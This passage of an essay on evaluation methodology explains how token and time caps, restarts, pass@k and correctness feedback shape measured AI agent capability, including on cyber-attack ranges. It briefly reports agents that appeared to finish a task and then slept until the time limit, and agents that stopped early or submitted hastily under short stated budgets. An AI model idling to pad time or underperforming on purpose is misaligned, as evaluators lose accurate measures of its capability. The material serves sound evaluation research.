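Solver competitions have the same problem. When the 2025 SAT Competition moved to machines with 30 gigabytes of memory instead of 128, several runs crashed at 20 gigabytes. Beyer and colleagues nevertheless recommend always setting an explicit memory limit, because otherwise the memory available to a program depends on what else is running on the machine.

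### How Terminal-Bench set its limits

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, task contributors set the time, processor and memory limits based on their own experience, and some limits were too tight. For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits that had caused failures, generally to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the checking program needed. A known solution can therefore run within the limits, but an agent also needs time to find one. On version 2.1, more than half of the failed runs still ended in a timeout.

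Version 3.0, released in July 2026, had 74 new tasks, and agents were told how long they had for each. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an account by one of the benchmark's reviewers, reports that agents failed some of these tasks because the budget was too small for the work.

To set the limits for version 4.0, released in August 2026, the maintainers first ran the tasks with far more time, processor power and memory than they expected agents to need. They then looked for a lower setting that left the scores unchanged, and chose a limit of 8 hours for every task. AISI uses a related approach for tokens, raising the cap until the score stops improving.

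Leading models now rarely or never reach the 8-hour limit. Terminal-Bench describes one exception, Sonnet 5, which sometimes reached it. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and its running times varied widely. It also exceeded its output limit on some calls, and the maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens per call. A limit that is generous for most models can still lower the score of a model that uses more time or tokens, so evaluators should recalibrate as new models appear.

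The maintainers also introduced a version numbering rule that shows which old results remain valid. If they change the tasks, the tools or the resources available to agents, the first part of the number increases and every model needs new runs. If they change only the checking program, the second part increases and they can regrade the saved work. Changes to documentation affect only the third part, and the old scores stand. The longer time limits are one reason the new version was 4.0 and not 3.1. Longer limits call for new runs because they can change what an agent does from the start of a run.

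### Telling agents their limit

Agents that know their limit may plan around it, so a limit can affect scores even when few runs time out. Cole and colleagues tested this by telling Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours. With eight hours, it scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. No run reached its limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The agents that expected four hours stopped sooner, often after about one hour on the aircraft task.

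This behaviour differs between models. Across a 128-fold range of limits, Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of the time allowed, while the two GPT models used nearly all of it. GLM-5.3 worked for the same time and scored the same on the aircraft task whether its stated limit was eight or sixteen hours.

How much a stated time limit affects an agent also depends on the task. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work for a stated duration. When the duration was 16 times as long, GPT-6 Astra worked 12.1 times as long on the same task, but Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long. Fable responded much more strongly on open-ended tasks, where there was always something left to improve. The OWE-Bench tasks are also open-ended, because they have no pass mark. The stated limit may matter less on a cyber task that ends when the agent finds a flag, although an agent that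 expects little time could still give up sooner.

Time spent is also an imperfect measure of effort. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent appeared to finish the task and then put itself to sleep until the time was up.

Agents are also poor at judging how much budget they need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four environments, and in every environment, every model underestimated how much more budget it would need more often than it overestimated it. A running count may help. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* showed agents how many commands they had used, because without the count they tended to explore until the budget ran out and submit nothing.

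Nabi and colleagues found no clear effect of knowing a small token cap, but Opus had hours to plan. An attacker can tell an agent that it has several days, so an evaluator who states a short limit may underestimate what the attacker could achieve. The evaluator can check for this by running the same tasks with two different stated limits and an actual cap long enough that no run reaches it.

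## Raise the cap until the score stops rising

The most direct way to find out whether a cap is too tight is to set it much higher than seems necessary and see whether the score keeps rising. One set of long runs is enough.

### Reading lower caps from the same runs

The evaluator runs every task at the high cap and records how many tokens each run used before it first succeeded. The score at a lower cap is the share of runs that succeeded within that cap. Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs with a cap of 40 million tokens. Six succeed, after 0.6, 1.5, 3, 7, 12 and 26 million tokens, and the other four fail.

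| Cap in tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% |
| 5 million | 30% |
| 10 million | 40% |
| 20 million | 50% |
| 40 million | 60% |

McFadyen and colleagues use the same calculation in a form that also allows partial credit. Let s<sub>i</sub> be the best score that run i reaches, and κ<sub>i</sub> the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. For N runs, the curve is

F(t) = (1/N) · Σ s<sub>i</sub> · 1(κ<sub>i</sub> ≤ t),

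where 1(κ<sub>i</sub> ≤ t) equals 1 if the run reached its best score within t tokens and 0 otherwise.

Using the same runs for every cap also removes the random variation between separate sets of runs. Suppose an evaluator made 355 separate runs at each of two caps, and the true success rate was 60% at both. The difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points, which could hide a small effect of the cap or create the appearance of one. With a single set of runs, the difference is the share of runs that succeeded after the lower cap but within the higher one.

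The method is valid only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower cap. Otherwise, the evaluator has to test that cap separately. METR's agents, for example, are told how many tokens they have left. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) raises the concern that an agent with too few tokens might "panic" and submit many of its solutions at the end. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a reminder to submit, given shortly before the limit, caused a small jump at the end of some models' curves.

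Such a jump means that a curve from runs capped at 32 million tokens understates the score an agent would get with a cap of 16 million, because that agent would get its reminder just before 16 million. The jump also makes the score seem to be rising fast at the cap, when a higher cap might only postpone the jump.

The evaluator also needs to know when the agent solved the task, not just when it stopped. If the software checks the work only at the end of a run, the recorded token count includes any tokens the agent used after it had a working solution.

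### The slope at the cap

To measure whether a score is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log<sub>10</sub>(2).

Here y is the score in percentage points, and g is the number of points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if it kept rising at the same rate. In the example above, the score is 50% at 20 million tokens and 60% at 40 million. Since log<sub>10</sub>(2) is about 0.301, g is 10/0.301, or about 33 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off if g is below 1.

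That threshold is so strict that one run can decide whether a curve counts as still rising. A slope of 1 is only 0.3 points per doubling. Each model had 355 runs on the 71 hacking tasks, so the slope is 0.9 if one run succeeds between half the cap and the full cap, and 1.9 if two do. On a mathematics benchmark with only 60 runs per model, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5.

An absence of late successes doesn't prove that the curve is flat. If none of 355 independent runs succeeds in the second half of the budget, the true share of runs that succeed that late could still be as high as 0.8% at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a slope of about 2.8. The uncertainty is greater in practice because repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results. Evaluators should report the number of late successes along with the slope.

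### Seven benchmarks with high caps

McFadyen and colleagues used this method to find out how much published evaluations miss. Their main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They tested them on five benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, which consist mainly of software tasks
- FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems
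- Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many fields
- HealthBench Hard, which grades responses to medical conversations against criteria that doctors wrote.

They also analysed existing results from two cyber tests. Ten models had attempted the 71 hacking tasks, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The whole study covered 12 models.

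In the main experiment, each model had five runs at each task with correctness feedback and five without, except on the two cyber tests, where all runs had feedback. With feedback, the agent learned after every submission whether it was right, and the run ended at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, it learned how many points it had scored. Without feedback, it learned only that its answer had been saved. In both conditions, it could revise its answer or try something else up to 999 times, until it ran out of tokens or got stuck repeating itself.

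All models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with the model's own summary of them, a technique called context compaction.

The table compares scores at the study's caps with scores at the top of the usual published budget range. The ± figures show the spread between models. The last column converts the average gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens.

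| Benchmark | Tasks | Published budget | Cap in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
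| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Scores rose much less on Terminal-Bench than on Humanity's Last Exam, but the token budget rose by only 37% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 78-fold on Humanity's Last Exam. For the same proportional increase in tokens, Terminal-Bench scores rose more. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the cap of 10 million tokens, so the small gain doesn't mean that this budget was enough.

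For most tasks, the published budget for Terminal-Bench is also lower than it appears in the table. Its time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, which McFadyen and colleagues estimated to be equivalent to about 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens. The median limit is 15 minutes, so at least half the tasks have a budget much closer to 1 million tokens than to 7.3 million.

Two accounts of the same research seem to contradict each other because they measure the gain from different starting budgets. In its summary, UK AISI reports that larger budgets raised performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, while the gains in the table are 1.3 and 0.3 points. UK AISI measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million, whereas McFadyen and colleagues started from the top of the published range, after most of the improvement had already happened.

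The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is almost as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath result is the less certain of the two because it is based on 12 problems, some of which newer models may have seen in training.

Whether the curves levelled off depended on the benchmark. All ten models were still improving on the hacking tasks at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the published 16,000 tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. Opus 4.5's score was still rising only in the runs without feedback, and Opus 4.6's only in the runs with feedback. That difference may be due to chance, since two late successes in 500 runs are enough to put a curve above the threshold for still rising.

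### Cyber tasks with up to 100 million tokens

The hacking results build on an earlier study by UK AISI and the AI security company Irregular. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its own private set of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. According to AISI, models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who capped runs at 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. Older models gained less from the larger budget. AISI later found that the latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million tokens.

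AISI acknowledges that the study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that its curves and plateaus could shift with more data. The researchers also could not say how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the models. Irregular's results partly corroborate AISI's, since they show the same pattern on different tasks and with a limit on turns instead of tokens.

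Single hacking tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models on two ranges, a 32-step one called The Last Ones and a seven-step simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to use the larger budget, so anyone who could pay for it could use it.

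The 59% is a relative increase. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports an average of 16 with up to 100 million. That is a rise from 31% of the steps to 50%, or about 19 percentage points. The industrial system remained difficult even with more tokens, and even the most recent models in the study averaged no more than 1.4 of its seven steps.

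Some models had fewer runs at the higher budgets. Sonnet 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. If the number of runs changes partway along a curve, some of the rise or fall after that point may reflect which runs continued. Evaluators can avoid this by drawing the curve only from runs that had the full cap.

According to UK AISI, no model completed the whole attack in The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, in three of ten runs with up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it in six of ten. With a cap of 10 million, neither version would have finished it in any run.

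The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version had levelled off. It had completed most of the attack and had little left to gain. Sonnet 4.5 had also levelled off, but probably because it had reached the limit of its ability after a few steps.

When a model succeeds in every run, evaluators need harder tasks, not a higher cap. AISI has since built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the hardest one in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

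### Evidence that larger budgets add little

Larger budgets made much less difference in METR's tests of software work. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per run, its highest budget up to then, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. In a preliminary measurement of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the model's estimated time horizon. These findings agree with the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro, and AISI cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own cyber findings apply to all software tasks.

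The tasks must account for some of the difference, because Opus 4.5 was also among the models still improving on AISI's hacking tasks at 50 million tokens. Task length may be one factor. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, UK AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. The number of tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needed five to ten times as many tokens. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and a one-hour task took millions.

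If most tasks in a set are short, scores will level off early, even if the same agent could benefit from more tokens on longer tasks. But task length may not be the whole explanation, since the longest task in UK AISI's set takes an expert only about 12 hours. AISI suggests that extra tokens also help more when agents can check their own work, and help little when feedback is weak or absent, as on HealthBench.

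Early plateaus were common in older models. AISI reports that, until late 2025, many models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers another explanation. The first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, probably benefited from extra computation only up to the largest amount they had used on a task in training. Some newer models keep improving beyond that amount. Outsiders can't easily test this explanation because they don't know how much computation developers used per task in training. If it is right, evaluators can't assume that a plateau in one generation of models will hold for the next.

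Longer runs can also make results worse. McFadyen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which this happened, but their own curves could not show it because they counted a run as successful from its first correct answer, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When they instead scored the runs without feedback by the first or last answer, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a correct answer and then made it worse.

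The right score depends on whether the user could recognise a correct answer. Someone trying to break into a computer knows when an attempt has worked, so one correct attempt is enough. Someone with five different answers to a medical question may not know which to trust, so scoring the best of the five would overstate how much the model helped.

### Plateaus created by the protocol

A curve can level off because the agent has reached the limit of its ability, or because the evaluation's rules stop it from using the rest of the budget. In the runs without feedback, the rule against repeated answers ended more than 90% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks, so most of the larger budget went unused.

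On Humanity's Last Exam, going beyond the published budget raised scores by 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 points with it. Opus 4's score levelled off before the cap without feedback but was still rising at the cap with it. The model, questions and cap were the same in both conditions, so the plateau without feedback was not a fixed limit of the model.

The hidden limits described earlier, such as a full context window or a cap on turns, can have the same effect. In the main experiment, the software also stopped any command that took longer than 180 seconds.

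One check is to count how many runs were still active in the second half of the budget. Suppose two evaluations each have 100 runs and 60 successes, and every success came in the first half of the budget. In the first evaluation, all 40 failed runs continued to the cap. In the second, only two did, and other limits ended the remaining 38 early. The success curves could be identical, but only the first evaluation gives much evidence that extra tokens would not help.

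Evaluators can also rerun some unsolved tasks, changing one rule at a time, for example by raising the turn limit, adding compaction or switching the scaffold. If a change produces new successes, the protocol caused at least part of the plateau. If no change does, a limit in the model is more likely, though several separate attempts might still succeed where one long run fails.

McFadyen and colleagues used only one scaffold, so they present their results as a lower bound. METR's comparison suggests that a different general-purpose scaffold would not always change much. METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, and Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with a simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a tie. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%. But METR tested only two models in this comparison, and a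 scaffold designed to coordinate many agents over very large budgets could give a different result.

### Choosing where to stop

For hard tasks, the score may keep rising beyond any budget the evaluator can afford. Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the cap is very low, because few runs succeed. It falls as the cap rises, then increases again once most of the extra money goes to runs that will never succeed. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult tasks, and AISI suggests setting the cap where the cost per success is lowest, as a compromise between missing successes and overspending.

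However, the score is still rising at that point. Let C(b) be the average number of tokens per run with cap b, and suppose that every run continues until it succeeds or reaches the cap. Raising the cap by one token adds 1 − F(b) tokens to the average, because only the unfinished runs continue. The cost per success, C(b)/F(b), is therefore lowest where

F′(b) / (1 − F(b)) = F(b) / C(b).

The left side is the hazard, the chance that an unfinished run succeeds with its next token. The right side is the average number of successes per token so far, which is above zero, so the hazard is too. For example, if half the runs have succeeded and the average run has used 5 million tokens, an unfinished run at the cap that uses the fewest tokens per success has roughly a 10% chance of succeeding in the next million. This cap suits questions about low-budget misuse, but it is too low for estimating what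 a well-funded attacker could achieve.

The evaluator can choose a first cap from the time humans need for the longest tasks. They should treat UK AISI's relationship between human time and tokens as a minimum, because it uses the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task and leaves out tasks that no agent solved. If the slope at the first cap is well above 1, the evaluator can double the cap and measure again.

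Doubling the cap takes fewer tokens if the evaluator has saved the state of each unfinished run and can resume it. In the ten-run example, raising the cap from 40 million to 80 million tokens and resuming the four unfinished runs would use at most 160 million more tokens. Restarting all ten could use about 370 million, if the six successful runs took as long as before.

If the money runs out while the score is still rising, the evaluator has only a lower bound on the model's capability. UK AISI is working on ways to predict the score at high budgets from cheaper runs.

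## Choose between one long attempt and several short ones

Someone with 10 million tokens to use on a task can put them all into one run or start ten runs of 1 million each. Raising the cap tests only the single long run, but an attacker could choose the short ones. Ten short runs work far better than one long run on some tasks and never work on others.

### When a fresh start helps

A restart means stopping an unsuccessful run and starting the task again from scratch. Whether this helps depends on the hazard, which is the chance that a run succeeds in its next small step. If the hazard falls as a run goes on, a new run has better prospects than the old one, so restarting helps. If the hazard is constant, restarting makes no difference. If it rises, the old run is getting closer to success, and restarting wastes its work.

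Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, put this into a formula. Let λ<sub>u</sub> be the hazard at step u. A run that has gone t steps without success and has r steps left will succeed with probability

1 − (1 − λ<sub>t+1</sub>)(1 − λ<sub>t+2</sub>)…(1 − λ<sub>t+r</sub>).

A fresh run with the same r steps will succeed with probability

F(r) = 1 − (1 − λ<sub>1</sub>)(1 − λ<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − λ<sub>r</sub>).

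Restarting is better when the second number is larger. The hazard must be that of the individual task, not the falling hazard of a mixed set, because restarting a run does not make its task easier.

*Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) shows that restarts reduce the average running time if the median is less than half the mean. An attempt stopped at the median succeeds half the time, so success takes two attempts on average, and the average total running time is at most twice the median. In the earlier lognormal example, the median was 1 million tokens and the mean was about 14 million, so restarting every 1 million tokens would cut the average to 2 million or less.

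Restarting helps little when running times vary little. For lognormal running times, Lorenz found the gain marginal unless one standard deviation multiplies the running time by more than about 2.2. In the coding data described earlier, the longest of four runs used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, which would correspond to a factor of only about 1.4. Restarts would then save almost nothing on runs that were going to succeed, so the better reason to restart a coding agent is that some runs will never succeed.

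### The best cutoff

Suppose someone restarts every run that reaches c tokens. An attempt uses C(c) tokens on average and succeeds with probability F(c), so success takes 1/F(c) attempts and C(c)/F(c) tokens on average. Irregular proposed the same measure for choosing a cap, but here it applies to a single task. The cap that minimises it is therefore also the best point to restart.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that no other schedule has a lower average running time than always restarting at this best cutoff. The best cutoff may be infinite, which means never restarting. Finding it requires the distribution of running times, which people rarely know for a new task.

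For an unknown distribution, they proposed a universal sequence of run lengths: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and so on. Each extension repeats everything so far and adds a run twice as long as the longest. The first seven runs devote 4 units of time to each of the lengths 1, 2 and 4. Because time is split equally among the lengths, the right one never goes untried for long. If the best fixed cutoff takes ℓ units on average, the universal sequence takes at most a constant multiple of ℓ log ℓ, whatever the distribution. No other sequence can improve on that guarantee by more than a constant factor.

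Lorenz considers the logarithmic factor too large to ignore in practice when something is known about the distribution. But a badly chosen fixed cutoff can be much worse than never restarting.

The guarantee also assumes that the user can keep going until a run succeeds. With a unit of 1 million tokens and a total of 10 million, the universal sequence gives no run more than 2 million.

### Two tasks and 10 million tokens

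With a fixed total budget B, someone can make q runs of length c and one shorter run with the remaining r tokens. If none of the runs ends early without success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − F(c))<sup>q</sup> (1 − F(r)).

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task within its first 1 million tokens, and never solves it later in the same run. This may happen, for example, because the agent commits at the start to either a promising approach or a hopeless one. A single run of 10 million tokens then still succeeds only 20% of the time, while at least one of ten independent runs of 1 million tokens succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%.

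Suppose another task requires at least 5 million tokens of work. Ten runs of 1 million tokens would all fail, while one run of 10 million might succeed.

If an evaluator stops both agents at 1 million tokens and neither has succeeded, the evaluator cannot distinguish these cases from that result alone. Jain and Vedam proved that no cutoff is best for every task. For any cutoff below the total budget, there is a distribution of running times for which one uninterrupted run does better than restarting at the cutoff. If the budget allows at least two runs of the cutoff length, there is also a distribution for which restarting does better.

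Some real evaluations also need one long run. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens, but no model did so with fewer than 30 million. Ten runs of 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed.

The best split can also lie between the extremes. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents on a shape-packing puzzle where they could keep improving their solutions. With 100 million tokens in total, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. On the usual Elo scale, a 264-point lead means winning about 82% of pairwise comparisons. Larger budgets favoured more sessions, since each could still be long enough to make progress.

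### A cutoff that suits one model can hurt another

Jain and Vedam tested restarts on coding agents. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash five runs at each of seven tasks, with up to 30 turns per run, and checked the code after every action. They then used the recorded runs to calculate what each restart schedule would have achieved with 30 turns in total.

| Schedule | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
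|---|---|---|
| One run of 30 turns | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| Restart after 16 turns | 85.1% | 26.3% |
| Universal sequences, range tested | 45.7% to 67.4% | 0% |

Luna usually solved a task within 16 turns, whereas DeepSeek often needed more than 20. Restarting after 16 turns therefore stopped many DeepSeek runs that would have succeeded. The universal sequences scored zero with DeepSeek because none included a run long enough for it to finish a task.

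Luna's gain of 2.3 points is weak evidence that restarting helps even that model, since it came from a single failed run. When Jain and Vedam added 12 new tasks, Luna scored 68.2% with the 16-turn cutoff and 68.4% without it. An evaluator who chose the cutoff based on Luna's results and applied it to both models would have widened Luna's lead from 14 points to 59.

Restarting an agent after it has stopped, by contrast, doesn't interrupt its work. On four harder tasks, Jain and Vedam gave Luna 20 runs of up to 60 turns. Seventeen ended early after three malformed replies in a row, and only one of the 20 succeeded. They calculated that using the leftover turns for a new run would have raised the success rate from 5% to 9%. These figures rest on very few successes, but many agents stop with most of their budget unused, and a real user could use the rest for another attempt.

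### pass@k

The usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. Evaluators often estimate it from a larger number of runs, n. If s of them succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (n − s choose k) / (n choose k),

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs from n. For example, there are 252 ways to pick five runs from ten. If three of the ten succeeded, 21 of those sets contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The evaluator does this for each task and averages the results.

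Using pass@k to predict what a user could achieve assumes, among other things, that the runs are independent, so that one failure does not affect the next attempt. An agent that retries in the same conversation can read its earlier mistakes and may learn from them or repeat them.

An evaluator cannot calculate pass@k from the average success rate, even when runs are independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites a coding agent, USEagent, that solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five fresh attempts. If every task had the same 33.2% chance of being solved, five attempts would have solved 86.7%.

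Yang attributes a similar shortfall in another coding product to failed attempts left in the conversation. The product solved 76.1% of tasks in one attempt and 81.2% in three. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success on every task, three attempts would solve 98.6%. But differences in task difficulty could also produce this gap, as they did with USEagent, so the result does not show that earlier failures hurt later attempts.

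The second assumption is that someone can recognise a success. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound for this reason. The agents it tested could often produce a correct answer in one of several attempts but could not reliably pick it out, so the practical gain was limited.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes, and more attempts give them more chances to err. If a checker wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability p, and its errors are independent, it accepts at least one of k bad answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. If p is 1%, this probability is about 10% for ten bad answers and 63% for a hundred.

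### One run or ten at the same total cost

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs with a tenth of the tokens each. They calculated both results from the recorded runs in their main experiment and averaged them over six models. The last column gives the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs overtake one at |
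|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |

Ten runs did better than one long run on every benchmark at the full budget, though the margin varied widely. Agents can answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench without tools or a persistent environment, so starting over loses little. On the other three benchmarks, an agent has to spend tokens exploring files or building up a calculation before it can succeed. With a total of 3 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a single run did better than ten runs of 300,000 tokens each.

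The gains on the last two benchmarks are slight. On FrontierMath's 12 tasks, a difference of 0.028 is about a third of a task per model. With at most ten runs per task, pass@10 counts a task as solved if any run succeeded, so one lucky run can change the result.

The large gain on HealthBench may also be partly due to grading errors. For this comparison, the researchers counted an answer as a success if it scored above about 0.38. Their check of the AI grader found that its errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24 and were about as likely to be too high as too low. They argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but pass@10 needs only one of ten answers to pass. If ten answers all deserved 0.30, independent errors of that size would lift at least one above 0.38 99% of the time. The errors tended to cluster on particular questions, which would reduce this effect by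 an unknown amount. Grading on Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable, with only one of 2,186 wrong answers accepted in the check, so the gain there is probably real.

On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on Terminal-Bench. Newer models solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves less room to improve, but that alone cannot explain why ten runs did worse. These models also seem to make better use of a long run. The trend is tentative because it is based on only six models, but it suggests that evaluators who make many short runs may increasingly underestimate new models.

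McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison on cyber tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested 12 long tasks, including exploit development, and used a checker to score every attempt. With a fairly small model and 100 agents in total, ten teams of ten cooperating agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. The separate agents had many chances but scored low on average, while the large team had only one chance. A well-funded attacker could combine both approaches, so neither one long run nor many separate runs necessarily shows the most a given budget can achieve.

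### Repeated submissions and correctness feedback

An agent can also try again within a run by submitting another answer while keeping what it has learned. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much resubmitting raised the success rate above that of the first submission, with and without feedback on correctness. They counted a run as successful if any submission was correct.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
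|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Repeated submission helped on all five benchmarks, and feedback increased the gain on each. However, the effect of feedback on eventual success was statistically significant only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On those two, successful runs with feedback needed slightly more submissions than those without. Feedback therefore seems to have helped by keeping agents searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

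Agents reached 90% of their total gains within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam they needed 12 or 13 submissions, most of which were short attempts at an answer. On Terminal-Bench they needed five submissions with feedback and 14 without.

Feedback can also let an agent succeed by elimination. On a question with five options, an agent that learns after each guess whether it was right will find the answer within five tries, even if it knows nothing about the subject. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. A task with few plausible answers needs a similar precaution, such as a limit on submissions.

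Whether an evaluation should include feedback depends on what the attacker could find out. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. An attacker who has a copy of the target software can test an exploit on it thousands of times, so unlimited submissions with feedback are a reasonable model of that case.

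An attacker on a live network still learns whether a password or exploit worked, but each failure may lock an account or alert the defenders. An evaluator can represent this by giving the agent feedback but limiting its attempts, or by ending the run when the agent triggers an alarm.

Feedback is least realistic for advice that the user cannot easily check. Someone who asks a model how to fix a failed laboratory procedure may need weeks of work to find out whether the answer was right. Telling the agent immediately whether it was right would give it information that this user does not have. Here, the evaluator can withhold feedback and score only the answer the agent finally chooses.

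## Divide the evaluation budget among tasks, repeats and run length

With a fixed amount of money, an evaluator can run more tasks, run each task more often, or let each run last longer. The total cost is approximately

cost ≈ N × R × E[min(T, c)],

where N is the number of tasks, R is the number of runs per task, T is the running time, c is the cap, and E[…] is the average over runs. A successful run uses T tokens, and any other run uses up to c.

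Failed runs usually use most of the budget. Suppose 60% of runs succeed after an average of 5 million tokens and the rest continue to a cap of 50 million. The average run uses 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 23 million tokens, and failed runs use 87% of all tokens. Doubling the number of tasks or repeats would double token use, while doubling the cap would increase it by at most 87%.

A higher token limit uses less of the evaluation budget if the agent tends to give up early. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes a joint exercise in which one model reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens on 19% of the Cybench tasks it failed, and another, Model E, on about 81%. Doubling the limit to 5 million barely raised Model E's success rate, so most of the extra tokens led to no additional successes.

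Adding tasks makes the score depend less on which problems happen to be in the set. Repeating runs reduces the effect of luck and shows which tasks an agent solves reliably. Only a higher cap on run length can reveal successes that take longer than the current cap allows.

### Luck between runs

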